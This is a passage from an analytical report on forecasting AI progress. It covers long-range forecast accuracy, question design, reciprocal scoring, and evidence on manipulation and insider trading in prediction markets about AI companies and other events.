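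Time horizons show how quickly such errors grow. In March 2025, the longest task that models completed half the time was about an hour long. Someone who assumed that this length would double every six months, slightly faster than the average since 2019, would have forecast about ten hours for November 2026. In November 2026, METR reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with fourfold if they double every six months. If the faster rate continues, a forecast that assumes six-month doublings from now on will be too low by a factor of 2.5 after one year and more than 6 after two.

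## Accuracy and question design over long horizons

Most of the AI forecasts that researchers have scored looked no more than about three years ahead. A question about 2040 is harder, partly because more can happen before then and partly because nobody will know for years whether a forecaster was accurate. Researchers have devised several ways to assess forecasters without waiting that long, but have tested most of them only on short-term questions or small groups.

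### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

The most direct evidence comes from forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997, the last of which came due in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored them. In both years, forecasters gave the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power, and back the declaration with a verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible border changes and secessions. Only 13 people made forecasts in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The table compares their Brier scores with those of two simple rules.

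| | Nuclear, 5 years | Nuclear, 10 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 10 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the topic | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Always forecasting no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Always giving the true frequency | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

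At both 10 and 25 years, specialists and non-specialists beat a rule based on the true frequency of change. This is an achievement because nobody in 1997 could have known what that frequency would be over the next 25 years. Specialists were more accurate than non-specialists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a reply to commentators, measured how well the forecasts separated countries that went nuclear from those that did not. At 25 years, a specialist's forecast was higher for a country that went nuclear than for one that did not about 97% of the time, compared with 89% for other forecasters. For border changes, the figure was only about 75%. Specialists gave India, Pakistan and North Korea a 71% to 75% chance of going nuclear, about 20 percentage points more than the others did. They also gave Iran a 52% chance, and Iran has not declared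 itself a nuclear power.

These results probably make long-range forecasting look easier than it is. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they made accurate forecasts more likely by choosing topics that change slowly. AI benchmark scores can change more in a year than a country's nuclear status does in a generation. Many of the questions were also easy. Forecasters answered in steps of 10 percentage points, and 65% of all answers were zero.

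The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that expertise helps when an outcome has regular causes that outsiders do not already know. A country needs certain materials and a strong motive to build a nuclear bomb, whereas borders change for many local reasons. By that reasoning, specialists might predict well how much computing power a country will have in five years, since chip factories take years to build. Research has never been automated, so it is harder to see what regular causes they could use to predict when that will happen.

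The study also found that most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their forecasts for longer periods by less than a constant risk would imply. For example, if an event has a 10% chance in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. An agency can easily check for this error, although constant risk is a doubtful assumption when the technology keeps changing.

### Why older forecasts are little help

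Governments and companies have published long-range forecasts for decades. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to score them for a grant-making foundation and concluded that there was little to learn. Many were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which might or might not include a chess computer. Others were precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the available sources disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

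Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes their records hard to judge. Being right half the time is good for someone who was 50% confident but terrible for someone who was 90% confident. Most exercises also didn't include a simple method for comparison, such as continuing the trend, to show how hard the questions were. Muehlhauser found no sign that even the best-known exercises had planned to check their forecasts, so participants had little reason to be careful. The Good Judgment Project avoided most of these faults, but most of its questions ran for only one to six months.

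### What waiting does to markets and polls

Interest makes a market's price less informative as the payout gets further away. At 4% interest, $0.60 in ten years is worth about $0.41 today. A trader who thinks an event is 60% likely should therefore pay at most $0.41 for a contract that pays $1 in ten years if it happens. The opposite contract, which pays if the event does not happen, is worth about $0.27, and buying it at that price amounts to selling the original at $0.73. At any price between $0.41 and $0.73, the trader does better by leaving the money in the bank.

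| Years until payout | Buy "yes" only below | Sell "yes" only above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.58 | $0.62 |
| 5 | $0.49 | $0.67 |
| 10 | $0.41 | $0.73 |

The price of a ten-year contract could thus stay at $0.50 even if every trader knew that the true chance was 60%. The gap closes if the exchange pays the full 4% interest on deposits. Traders can also sell before the deadline, but then they are betting partly on what later traders will think.

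Prediction polls don't tie up participants' deposits, but participants still wait ten years for a score. Some will have lost interest by then, and the agency will have had to decide without knowing which forecasters to trust.

### Splitting a large question into smaller ones

A question cluster replaces one distant question with several that resolve sooner. INFER did this for national competitiveness in AI, asking about topics such as China's chip imports and the US rank in AI skills.

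Even perfect answers to these questions would not settle the large one, because someone has to decide how much each matters and sometimes even whether a higher figure indicates more or less competitiveness. High chip imports could mean that China's technology industry was growing fast, or that it still depended on foreign suppliers. The skills ranking, which came from LinkedIn, provides little information about a country where few people use the site. Researchers also have no agreed final measure of competitiveness, so they cannot test whether the cluster of questions tracked it.

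A conditional tree links a long-term outcome to earlier events. Forecasters estimate the chance of the outcome, then say how that chance would change if a particular earlier event happened. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) applied the method to whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their minds and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how informative the questions were.

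The researchers measured uncertainty with entropy, which for a probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Uncertainty about an outcome, measured as entropy in bits, is 1 when the outcome's probability is 50%, about 0.47 at 10%, and 0 when the answer is certain. A question's value is the share of this uncertainty that its answer should remove on average. A question about an event that would change everyone's mind but almost certainly won't happen therefore has little value.

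The researchers compared 13 of their interview questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions removed nine times as much uncertainty on average as the popular ones. Harm caused by AI accounted for 20% of the interview topics, compared with 7% of those on the platforms.

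These gains are large in relative terms, but they start from a very low base. The best interview question, about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 and governments responding badly, removed 6.3% of the uncertainty, while the best popular question removed 0.28%. The superforecasters made many of their judgements in under a minute, and a sample of eight is too small to support firm conclusions. The superforecasters valued questions about concrete harm, while the experts put more weight on whether developers could make AI systems reliably follow human intentions. An agency's choice of questions could therefore depend on whom it consults.

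The measure also shows only how much people expect to change their minds. Nobody knows yet whether they will do so when the answers arrive, or whether the change would be justified. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this starting in 2030.

Anyone can now forecast the extinction question and four of the best indicators in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), which is due to end on 1 July 2100. The extinction question is whether AI will reduce the human population below 5,000. If that happens, there will probably be nobody left to score the forecasts, so a forecaster who cares only about their ranking would do best to answer 0%.

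### Why a conditional forecast is not the effect of a policy

Officials might hope to use conditional questions to choose between policies. Suppose a government is more likely to introduce licences for powerful AI models if AI advances quickly.

| | AI advances quickly | AI advances slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this happening | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the government introduces licences | 80% | 20% |
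| Chance of a serious accident with licences | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of a serious accident without licences | 40% | 10% |

Licences reduce the chance of an accident in both columns. But an accurate forecaster would put that chance at 25% if the government introduces licences and only 16% if it does not, because the government mostly introduces them when AI has advanced quickly, and accidents are more likely then anyway. An official who took the difference between the two forecasts as the effect of licensing would wrongly conclude that licensing causes accidents.

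Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe the same trap with COVID-19 mask mandates, which governments were more likely to impose when deaths were rising. They suggest asking forecasters to assume that the policy starts immediately and everything else stays the same at first. In the licensing example, the forecasts would then be 17.5% with licences and 25% without, and the difference of 7.5 percentage points is the true average effect.

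Nobody can score a forecast of a policy's effect in the usual way, because only one of the two futures, with the policy or without it, will happen. An agency could award some research grants by lottery and score forecasts of their effects, but it cannot assign a national law at random.

IARPA's FOCUS programme addressed this problem for past events, asking how they might have gone differently. Agencies make such counterfactual forecasts whenever they draw lessons from a failure. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* gives the example of a review concluding that analysts would have avoided a mistake if they had double-checked their assumptions. IARPA notes that research in several fields has found "best practices" based on this kind of experience generally ineffective.

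This is why the programme uses simulations. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) takes a similar approach with AI forecasters and the strategy game Freeciv. The forecaster reads a report on the state of the game and answers questions about its future. The software then continues the game and scores the answers. Researchers can create rare events and alternative histories as often as they like. But a game has fixed rules, so success in it may not carry over to decisions about real AI companies.

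### Rewarding forecasts of other forecasts

Reciprocal scoring can reward forecasters without a known outcome. The organisers split good forecasters into two teams that cannot communicate and reward each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and answer honestly, the best way to match its median is to forecast as accurately as possible.

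Karger and colleagues first tested this on questions whose answers could be checked. In early June 2021, they asked 1,284 ordinary participants to forecast outcomes on 30 June, such as oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned participants to be rewarded for accuracy, for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, or by lottery. On a standardised scale where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which used participants' full range of estimates, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group but still better than the lottery group.

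The method therefore made people more careful, but the evidence covers less than four weeks. Everyone answering a short-term question about oil prices can look up much the same evidence. On a question about 2040, the panel might be badly wrong, and forecasters would be rewarded for matching its error.

The researchers' other study gives a hint of this. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They expected the largest benefit from combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they thought would save over 40,000 lives that year. Some later research supports parts of the ranking, such as placing bans on gatherings of more than 50 people low, but the evidence for stay-at-home orders was weaker.

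Their forecasts of total deaths were too low. The combined median was 280,000 for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021, but the actual figures were about 379,000 for 2020 and 317,000 for just the first nine months of 2021. So agreement between independent teams does not guarantee accuracy. Nobody can check the forecasts of the policies' effects as directly.

Reciprocal scoring can also fail if people expect little effort from each other. If everyone thinks the other team will copy the first figure on Google, copying it earns the best score. Friends on opposite teams could also coordinate their answers. The researchers propose anonymous teams and required written reasoning to prevent both problems. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, although the differences were small on average.

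For AI, private information may be the bigger problem. A forecaster who knows a fact that the other team doesn't will score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams usually find the same facts. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a document, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This argument holds for an obscure article but not for an unreleased model's test results, which the company keeps secret. The method would thus discourage the company's engineers from using their inside knowledge, which is the reason to consult them.

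In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also propose using forecasters' views of each other's judgements to rate questions, explanations and ways of reducing risk. They argue that the method would be worthwhile even if it improved forecasts only one to five years ahead. That seems a more realistic goal than improving forecasts for 2100.

### Repeating short questions

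An agency can also ask the same short-term question repeatedly, such as whether the longest task AI can complete will double in length within six months. The agency soon learns who is accurate and whether the whole group tends to guess too low. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, distinguishing skill from luck takes about 100 questions. With ten-year questions, a forecaster could spend much of a career building a record that long.

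It is hard to know whether short-range skill lasts. In the study of nuclear weapons, the specialists were slightly more accurate than the other forecasters at five years and had a larger lead at 25, which is encouraging. In 1997, the specialists also put the chance of nuclear war within 25 years at 11%, compared with 18% from the other forecasters, and scored better because no war happened. But for the next 100 years, the two groups gave 40% and 42%, so knowing which had the better record hardly changes the 100-year estimate.

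A single war before 2007 would also have reversed the ranking, giving the specialists a Brier score of 0.85 on those forecasts and the others 0.73. Forecasters who give disasters low probabilities score well in quiet years, whether or not those probabilities are right. Short-term questions about AI could likewise reward forecasters who expect the trend to continue, without showing who would notice that it was about to end.

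### Problems particular to AI

AI benchmarks become obsolete unusually fast. When models score close to 100%, a benchmark can no longer measure their improvement, and its makers may revise it or stop running it. In little over a year, models nearly solved FrontierMath's hardest tier, as measured on a revised version. If a ten-year question refers only to "FrontierMath", forecasters can't know which version will count or whether anyone will still publish scores. Question writers should specify the version, a backup source, and how the question will be resolved if both disappear.

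A company can also stop using a measure on its own, as OpenAI did with its persuasion rating. Many of the most useful facts, such as how much research a company's AI systems do, come only from its internal records. The company may choose which figures to publish and how to calculate them, and outsiders have little chance of checking them.

Forecasters may also give different dates for an AI milestone because they define it differently. One might call a system generally intelligent if it can do any office job, while another might require it to run a factory or make scientific discoveries unaided.

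A panel of experts can settle questions that are hard to define fully in advance. The question's writers name the panel and the date on which it will vote. Muehlhauser notes that human judges could make almost any vague forecast scorable, but often at too high a cost. Using judges also changes what people are forecasting, because they have to guess how the judges will vote.

Some questions in McCaslin and colleagues' study depend on the judgement of a few specific people, which can make them fragile. One depends on whether one researcher, Joe Carlsmith, says by 2030 that he is at least 90% confident that a certain kind of advanced AI exists, with a panel as backup. For another, the leaders of six organisations would be asked how much their field's safety research had reduced the risk from AI. Those leaders would be judging their own work, and one of the organisations, Oxford's Future of Humanity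 Institute, closed in 2024. An agency would do better to choose a larger panel with few ties to AI companies, name replacements in advance and publish the votes.

### A worked example

Suppose an official asks, "Will AI do most AI research by 2032?" The question needs a deadline, since "by 2032" could mean the start or the end of the year. It also needs a meaning for "most", because AI could write all the code while people still chose every experiment. Let a panel of nine outside researchers decide, in January 2033, whether AI did more than half the work of choosing, running and interpreting experiments at the leading company during 2032. The agency could then ask five earlier questions:

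- **Task length:** Will METR report, by 31 December 2028, that a public model completes tasks of at least 1,000 hours half the time?
- **Company reports:** Will at least two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind report, by 31 December 2029, that AI led most of their research projects?
- **Efficiency:** Will Epoch AI estimate, by 31 December 2029, that the computing power needed for a given level of performance fell at least tenfold in a year?
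- **Jobs:** Will the US Bureau of Labor Statistics report at least 25% fewer computer and information research scientists in May 2030 than in May 2026?
- **Panel:** Will the panel vote, by 30 June 2030, that AI already does at least a third of the research at the leading company?

All the probabilities in the table are invented. They start from a 60% chance that the answer to the large question is yes.

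| Question | Chance of "yes" if AI will do most research | Chance of "yes" if it will not | Large forecast after "yes" | Large forecast after "no" | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | 80% | 30% | 80% | 30% | 19% |
| Company reports | 60% | 10% | 90% | 40% | 21% |
| Efficiency | 50% | 30% | 71% | 52% | 3% |
| Jobs | 30% | 10% | 82% | 54% | 5% |
| Panel | 75% | 25% | 82% | 33% | 19% |

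Bayes' rule gives the new forecasts. For the task-length question, imagine 100 possible futures. AI does most research in 60 of them, and METR reports the 1,000-hour result in 80% of those, or 48. It also does so in 30% of the other 40, or 12. Of the 60 futures with that result, 48 are ones in which AI does most research, so

P(AI does most research | METR reports 1,000 hours) = (0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 80%

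If METR does not report it, 40 futures remain, and AI does most research in only 12 of them. The forecast falls to 30%.

The last column, which uses the same measure as the study of extinction questions, helps the agency decide where to focus its effort. The jobs question has an excellent source, but companies might hire more people to direct AI systems even as those systems took over the work, so a "no" hardly changes the forecast. The company reports would be very informative if they were honest. Officials who think the companies might exaggerate should raise the 10% figure. At 30%, a "yes" would move the large forecast only to 75%.

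The questions also overlap. If METR and the companies both answered "yes", multiplying the effects as though they were independent would raise the forecast to 96%. But the ability that METR measures would also help AI lead research projects. Suppose that, once METR has answered "yes", the chance that the companies do too is 70% if AI will do most research and 25% if it will not. The forecast is then about 92%, which leaves 8% doubt instead of 4%.

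The METR question may become impossible to resolve, because testing many 1,000-hour tasks would be slow and expensive. Each would take a skilled person about six months. The agency should decide now whether the panel will estimate the answer if METR stops publishing one.

A "yes" in 2028 might also lead the government to restrict automated research. In that case AI might not do most research in 2032, even if the 80% forecast was correct when officials read it. The agency could ask separately what would happen without new restrictions, but nobody could score that forecast if the government imposed them.

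## Evidence on manipulation and insider trading

Once a forecast can influence policy, some people stand to gain by distorting it, and others by trading on what they already know. Four acts are easy to confuse here, and each needs a different defence:

- pushing the price, for example to make officials think a dangerous AI ability is further off than it is
- changing the event, such as delaying a model's launch to win a bet on its release date
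- influencing whoever decides how the question is settled
- trading on secrets, which may actually make the price more accurate

### Why a manipulator might improve a market

Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* that manipulators can make prices more accurate. In their model, a manipulator wants the price to be near some target, which the other traders know only roughly. Suppose everyone expects an AI company to push down the forecast probability of a serious accident. The other traders allow for the push they expect, so on average it has no effect. The unpredictable part of the push acts like uninformed bets, and better-informed traders can profit from it.

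The profit from correcting manipulated prices gives traders a reason to do research. Suppose that investigating a question takes time worth 15 points to a trader. If the price is already right, the research earns nothing. If a manipulator has pushed the price of an event with a 50% chance up to 80%, a trader who discovers this might expect to gain 22 points by correcting it, so the research is worth doing. With enough such traders, prices could be more accurate on average than if nobody had tried to manipulate them.

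Hanson explains in *Rah Price Manipulators*, on Overcoming Bias, that the benefit of manipulation comes from people who trade differently because they expect it. If everyone else's trades stay the same, a manipulator's purchase moves the price in the wrong direction.

An early version of the argument, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), assumes that traders care only about their average winnings and can learn more by making an effort. But real traders may fear a large loss or have too little money to correct the price, and on some questions no amount of effort will help an outsider find the answer. The model's result is also about average accuracy, so an official relying on one day's price could still be misled.

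### What it costs to move a price

In a market with an automatic trading partner, the expected cost of manipulating a price is easy to calculate. Under the formula that SciCast and the classified market used, with the parameter b set at 100, a trader who moves a price from 50% to 80% gains 47 points if the event happens and loses 92 if it does not. If the true probability is 50%, the expected loss is 0.5 × 92 − 0.5 × 47, or about 22 points. If each point were worth a dollar, someone could move an official forecast by 30 percentage points at an average cost of about $22.

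The operator can make this more expensive by raising b, but that also raises the most the operator can lose.

| b, in dollars | Money the manipulator needs | Manipulator's expected loss | Operator's largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $92 | $22 | $69 |
| 10,000 | $9,200 | $2,200 | $6,900 |
| 1,000,000 | $920,000 | $220,000 | $690,000 |

Even the cost in the last row would not deter a company that expected to save $10 million by avoiding a new rule. But these figures apply only if nobody corrects the price. Each time other traders return it to 50%, the manipulator has to spend another 22 points (at b = 100) to push it back up, and in expectation that money goes to those traders. Manipulation could therefore cost a lot in a busy market but very little in one that nobody is watching.

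Prediction markets on even very large AI companies can be small. In early November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had a total trading volume of about $319,000, with only about $12,000 in each of two of its seven ranges. These figures count every trade since the market opened, so moving one of the prices would probably have cost much less.

### Tests of price manipulation

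Early laboratory experiments supported the optimistic view that markets can stay accurate despite manipulation. In an experiment published in 2006, Hanson, Oprea and the economist David Porter gave half the traders in some markets a bonus for a higher price. Those traders offered more, but the others took this into account when deciding which offers to accept, and prices remained as accurate as in markets without the bonus. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (2008), Oprea and Porter added outsiders who had to forecast an asset's value from its price alone. Some traders had a stake in these forecasts and tried to mislead the outsiders, but the researchers found no evidence that the forecasts became less accurate.

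Deck, Lin and Porter (2010), in *Affecting policy by manipulating prediction markets*, gave manipulators plenty of money and no reason to care about losing it. They could destroy the market's ability to pool information, and they misled people who relied on it. They mainly distorted completed trades, while offers that no one had yet accepted remained informative. An agency running a market could therefore publish those offers alongside the latest price.

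*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) describes several earlier studies outside the laboratory. The economist Colin Camerer placed bets on randomly chosen racehorses, then cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf made 15 bets in two linked markets on the 2000 US presidential election and found no lasting effect on prices. They also studied election markets from the early 20th century, when politicians often bet on themselves to look more likely to win. Such records show that people tried to manipulate prices, but it is hard to tell whether they succeeded because nobody knows what the prices would otherwise have been.

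The same difficulty affects the best-known modern case, analysed by David Rothschild and Rajiv Sethi. In the last two weeks of the 2012 presidential campaign, one trader on the betting site Intrade placed about a third of all the money bet on Mitt Romney, and lost nearly $4 million. The trader may have been trying to make Romney look competitive, protecting another investment, or wrong about Romney's chances.

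Rasooly and Rozzi avoided this problem by assigning their bets at random. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they chose 817 markets, many of them about AI, on Manifold, a forecasting site that then used play money. They pushed the price up 5 percentage points in some markets, pushed it down 5 points in others and left the rest alone. The gap between the raised and lowered markets was about 10 points at first, 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. They excluded markets that would have cost more than 200 units of play money ($2 at the site's exchange rate) to move.

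Prices recovered faster in some markets than in others.

| Markets | Share of the push undone after a week |
|---|---|
| All | 25% |
| Fewer traders than the median | 17% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% |
| Question not also on Metaculus | 23% |
| Question also on Metaculus | 47% |

The comparisons between types of market are less certain than the main result because the researchers did not randomly choose which markets had many traders or a matching question on Metaculus.

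Play money doesn't seem to explain the lasting effects. In a follow-up with 110 markets whose currency people could exchange for dollars, Rasooly and Rozzi pushed prices by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72 per market. The gap between the two groups shrank faster, but it remained six days later, the last day for which they had prices for every market.

Several differences could explain why the Manifold bets had a lasting effect and Camerer's did not. Races happen every day, and many bettors probably agree roughly on what a horse's odds should be. Voters and traders in 2000 could check a price against opinion polls. Most of the Manifold questions had no outside estimate, and the average market had only 27 traders, so people probably took the new price as evidence. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, a price moved about 40% of the way back when traders kept their own opinions, but not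 at all when they fully adopted the market price as their own estimate. The studies also differed in their ability to detect small, lasting effects. Rhode and Strumpf had only two linked markets, so they could hardly have distinguished a small effect after two months from the effect of ordinary news, whereas the Manifold experiment had hundreds of markets.

After 60 days, the remaining effects were small, with prices in each group about 3 percentage points from where they would have been. If the original price was right, an error of that size adds only 0.0009 to the expected Brier score, too little to notice in a table of accuracy. It would still matter to an official who had promised to act if the forecast passed 50% and saw a price of 49%. Rasooly and Rozzi made only one bet per market, and they think repeated betting could do more damage.

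Officials may also make worse decisions if they suspect manipulation. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, asked participants acting as managers to choose policies using market prices. The managers underused the prices when the market included manipulators. Suspicion also led them to choose worse policies even when nobody was manipulating the market.

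### Changing the event or the ruling

One person can decide the outcome of some bets. In October 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reciting a list of words that people had bet the company would or would not say. He did this openly and as a joke, but he changed who won the bets in a few seconds.

People who can change an event often also know about it early. GBH (2026) reported that Kalshi had suspended an editor for the YouTube star MrBeast and accused the editor of insider trading. The editor had traded about $4,000 and had "near-perfect trading success" on unlikely outcomes in markets about MrBeast's videos. But a video editor may also be able to decide which words stay in a video, so a rule against trading on secret information would address only part of the problem.

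Bettors who can't change an event may try to change the official ruling on its outcome. When users dispute an outcome on Polymarket, holders of the cryptocurrency token UMA vote on it, and people with more tokens get more votes. In March 2025 they ruled that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although it had not. One large holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the ruling contradicted its guidance but gave no refunds.

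Others have pressured the people who report the facts. In March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent at The Times of Israel, received death threats from gamblers who wanted him to rewrite his report of where an Iranian missile landed so that they would win a bet on Polymarket. Fabian had no part in the market. An AI evaluator could face the same pressure if a contract relied on its published score.

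The pressure will be greatest when an outcome falls near the boundary between two answers. Polymarket's question on Anthropic had one range from $1.5 to $1.75 trillion and another from $1.75 to $2 trillion. The Associated Press later put the company's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. With a result that close to the boundary, a technical choice, such as which shares to count, could decide who gets paid.

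### Trading on secrets

The clearest allegation of trading on a military secret involves the US raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, Gannon Van Dyke, a soldier who helped plan the raid, opened a Polymarket account eight days before the operation. Prosecutors allege that he bet about $33,000 on outcomes such as Maduro losing power by the end of January, and profited by about $410,000. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty (Inquisitr, *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000*, 2026). His trial was due to start on 7 December (Cohen, *US soldier faces trial on charges of gambling on Maduro ouster*, Reuters, 2026).

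If those figures are right, the winning contracts cost on average no more than about 7.5 cents for each dollar they paid out, so other traders thought a raid that month was unlikely. A government might welcome better-informed traders when it wants accurate forecasts, but not when it is planning a raid, because the target can watch the price too. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, describes such trades as broadcasting secrets to the world. Early in 2026, Israel also indicted two people for allegedly using military information to bet.

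Technology companies have had similar cases. In May 2026 prosecutors charged a Google software engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, with fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he looked up confidential data in an internal tool, risked about $2.75 million on related Polymarket contracts in late 2025 and made about $1.2 million. Fortune (2026) reported that the bets were on search trends. In September, Spagnuolo's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

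At OpenAI, the bets were about unreleased AI products. The company fired an employee who, according to an internal message quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI did not say what the employee had bet on. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* cites the data company Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 suspicious positions on subjects such as the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts together bet $309,486 on the launch date. A rumour can also cause a rush of new accounts, so this does not prove that all 13 belonged to insiders or people they had tipped off.

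Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has defended informed trading, telling an interviewer that "people going and having an edge to the market is a good thing." The strongest argument for tolerating insiders is that without them, a price may only average the guesses of people who don't know.

But the information may arrive too late to be useful for policy. The new accounts bet on OpenAI's browser less than two days before its launch, and Van Dyke allegedly started betting a week before the raid. A regulator who needs months to write a rule would gain little from such short notice. An employee could bet much earlier, but the money would be tied up for longer and the company might change its plans.

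Insiders can also drive other traders away. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and one in five potential sellers already knows whether it will happen. In 100 such cases, the 80 uninformed sellers will sell regardless, and the event will happen in 40 of those cases. The 20 insiders will sell only in the ten cases where the event won't happen. A buyer therefore makes 90 purchases and wins 40 of them, so a contract bought for 50 cents is worth only about 44. Outsiders who realise this will trade less, and prices will reflect less of what they know.

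### AI companies as interested forecasters

An AI company could commit all four acts on questions about its own models, because it controls release dates and many test results. It may also gain or lose from a policy that the forecast influences, even if it never places a bet.

A company might push forecasts in either direction. One that fears regulation might want forecasts of dangerous abilities to be low, while one that is raising money might want forecasts of progress to be high, and the same company could want both at once. In Hanson and Oprea's model, uncertainty about which way a manipulator will push is helpful because it creates errors that informed traders can profit from.

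In a market on a lab's own models, most of the informed traders work for the lab. Suppose outsiders think there is a 30% chance that a lab will announce a model with a certain hacking ability this year, and the lab already has one. If the lab secretly sells contracts until the price falls to 10%, outsiders might push it back to 30%, but they have no reason to go higher. If they suspect that the seller has inside information, they may leave it at 10%. Employees could correct the price, but the lab forbids them to trade, and an exchange may bar them too. Rules against insider trading therefore weaken the protection against price manipulation on the questions where outsiders know least.

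A company can also influence a test result without faking anything. If its model has a 40% chance of passing a threshold on each independent run, it has a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of passing at least once in five runs. The company can publish the best run if it wants a "yes", or withhold its scores until the question closes if it wants a "no". Resolution criteria should therefore specify who runs the test, how many times, and what happens if nobody publishes a score.

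Outside testers aren't always fully independent either. Epoch AI runs the FrontierMath benchmark, but OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of its problems. This doesn't show that OpenAI's scores were wrong, though a government basing a decision on such a test would want problems that no developer had seen.

### Comparing the defences

No single defence covers all four acts.

| Defence | What it makes harder | How someone could get round it |
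|---|---|---|
| Play money or an unpaid poll | Profiting from secrets or from changing the event | Push the forecast for other reasons, at almost no cost |
| Identity and employment checks | Insider trading, multiple accounts | Ask a friend to trade |
| Limits on stakes | Large pushes by one person | Recruit more people |
| Several sources for the answer | Influencing the ruling | Supply the data that all the sources use |
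| Weighting forecasters by their records | Pushing a poll with new accounts | Build up a good record first |

Politicians have also tried to move prices on play-money markets. Giberson's *More on Prediction Market Manipulation* describes a US congressional candidate who asked visitors to a campaign website to buy shares in the candidate's victory. The Manifold experiment suggests that the effects of such attempts on prices can last.

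Washenko (2026), in *Kalshi will require employment info for some bets*, called Kalshi's employment checks a minor hurdle for determined cheaters. The checks should still make investigations easier, since an exchange that knows where its customers work can compare suspicious trades with a company's announcements. Employers are also adding rules. AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026) reported in November that Apple had put restrictions on its staff in a formal filing.

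Limits on stakes can help, but their effect depends on the number of honest traders. In a market with b set at $10,000 and a limit of $50 per person, moving the price from 50% to 80% would take about 184 accounts. Moving it back would take about 94 honest traders, each risking the full $50. A national election market might have that many, but a market on an obscure licensing rule probably would not.

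To settle a question, an agency could ask three laboratories to run the same test and use the middle score. Someone would then have to influence two of them to be sure of changing the result. This works only if each laboratory tests the model itself, because if all three repeat a figure from the company's press release, there is only one source.

Participants in prediction polls can lie, even though there is no market price to manipulate. Weighting people by their records may not help much, because company employees may have excellent records from questions they already know the answers to. Suppose an employee answers 100 questions honestly, with an average Brier score of 0.10, then gives a 1% chance to an important event that goes on to happen. That forecast scores 0.98, but the employee's average rises only to about 0.109. The lie hardly affects their ranking, and nobody finds out until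 the event has happened.

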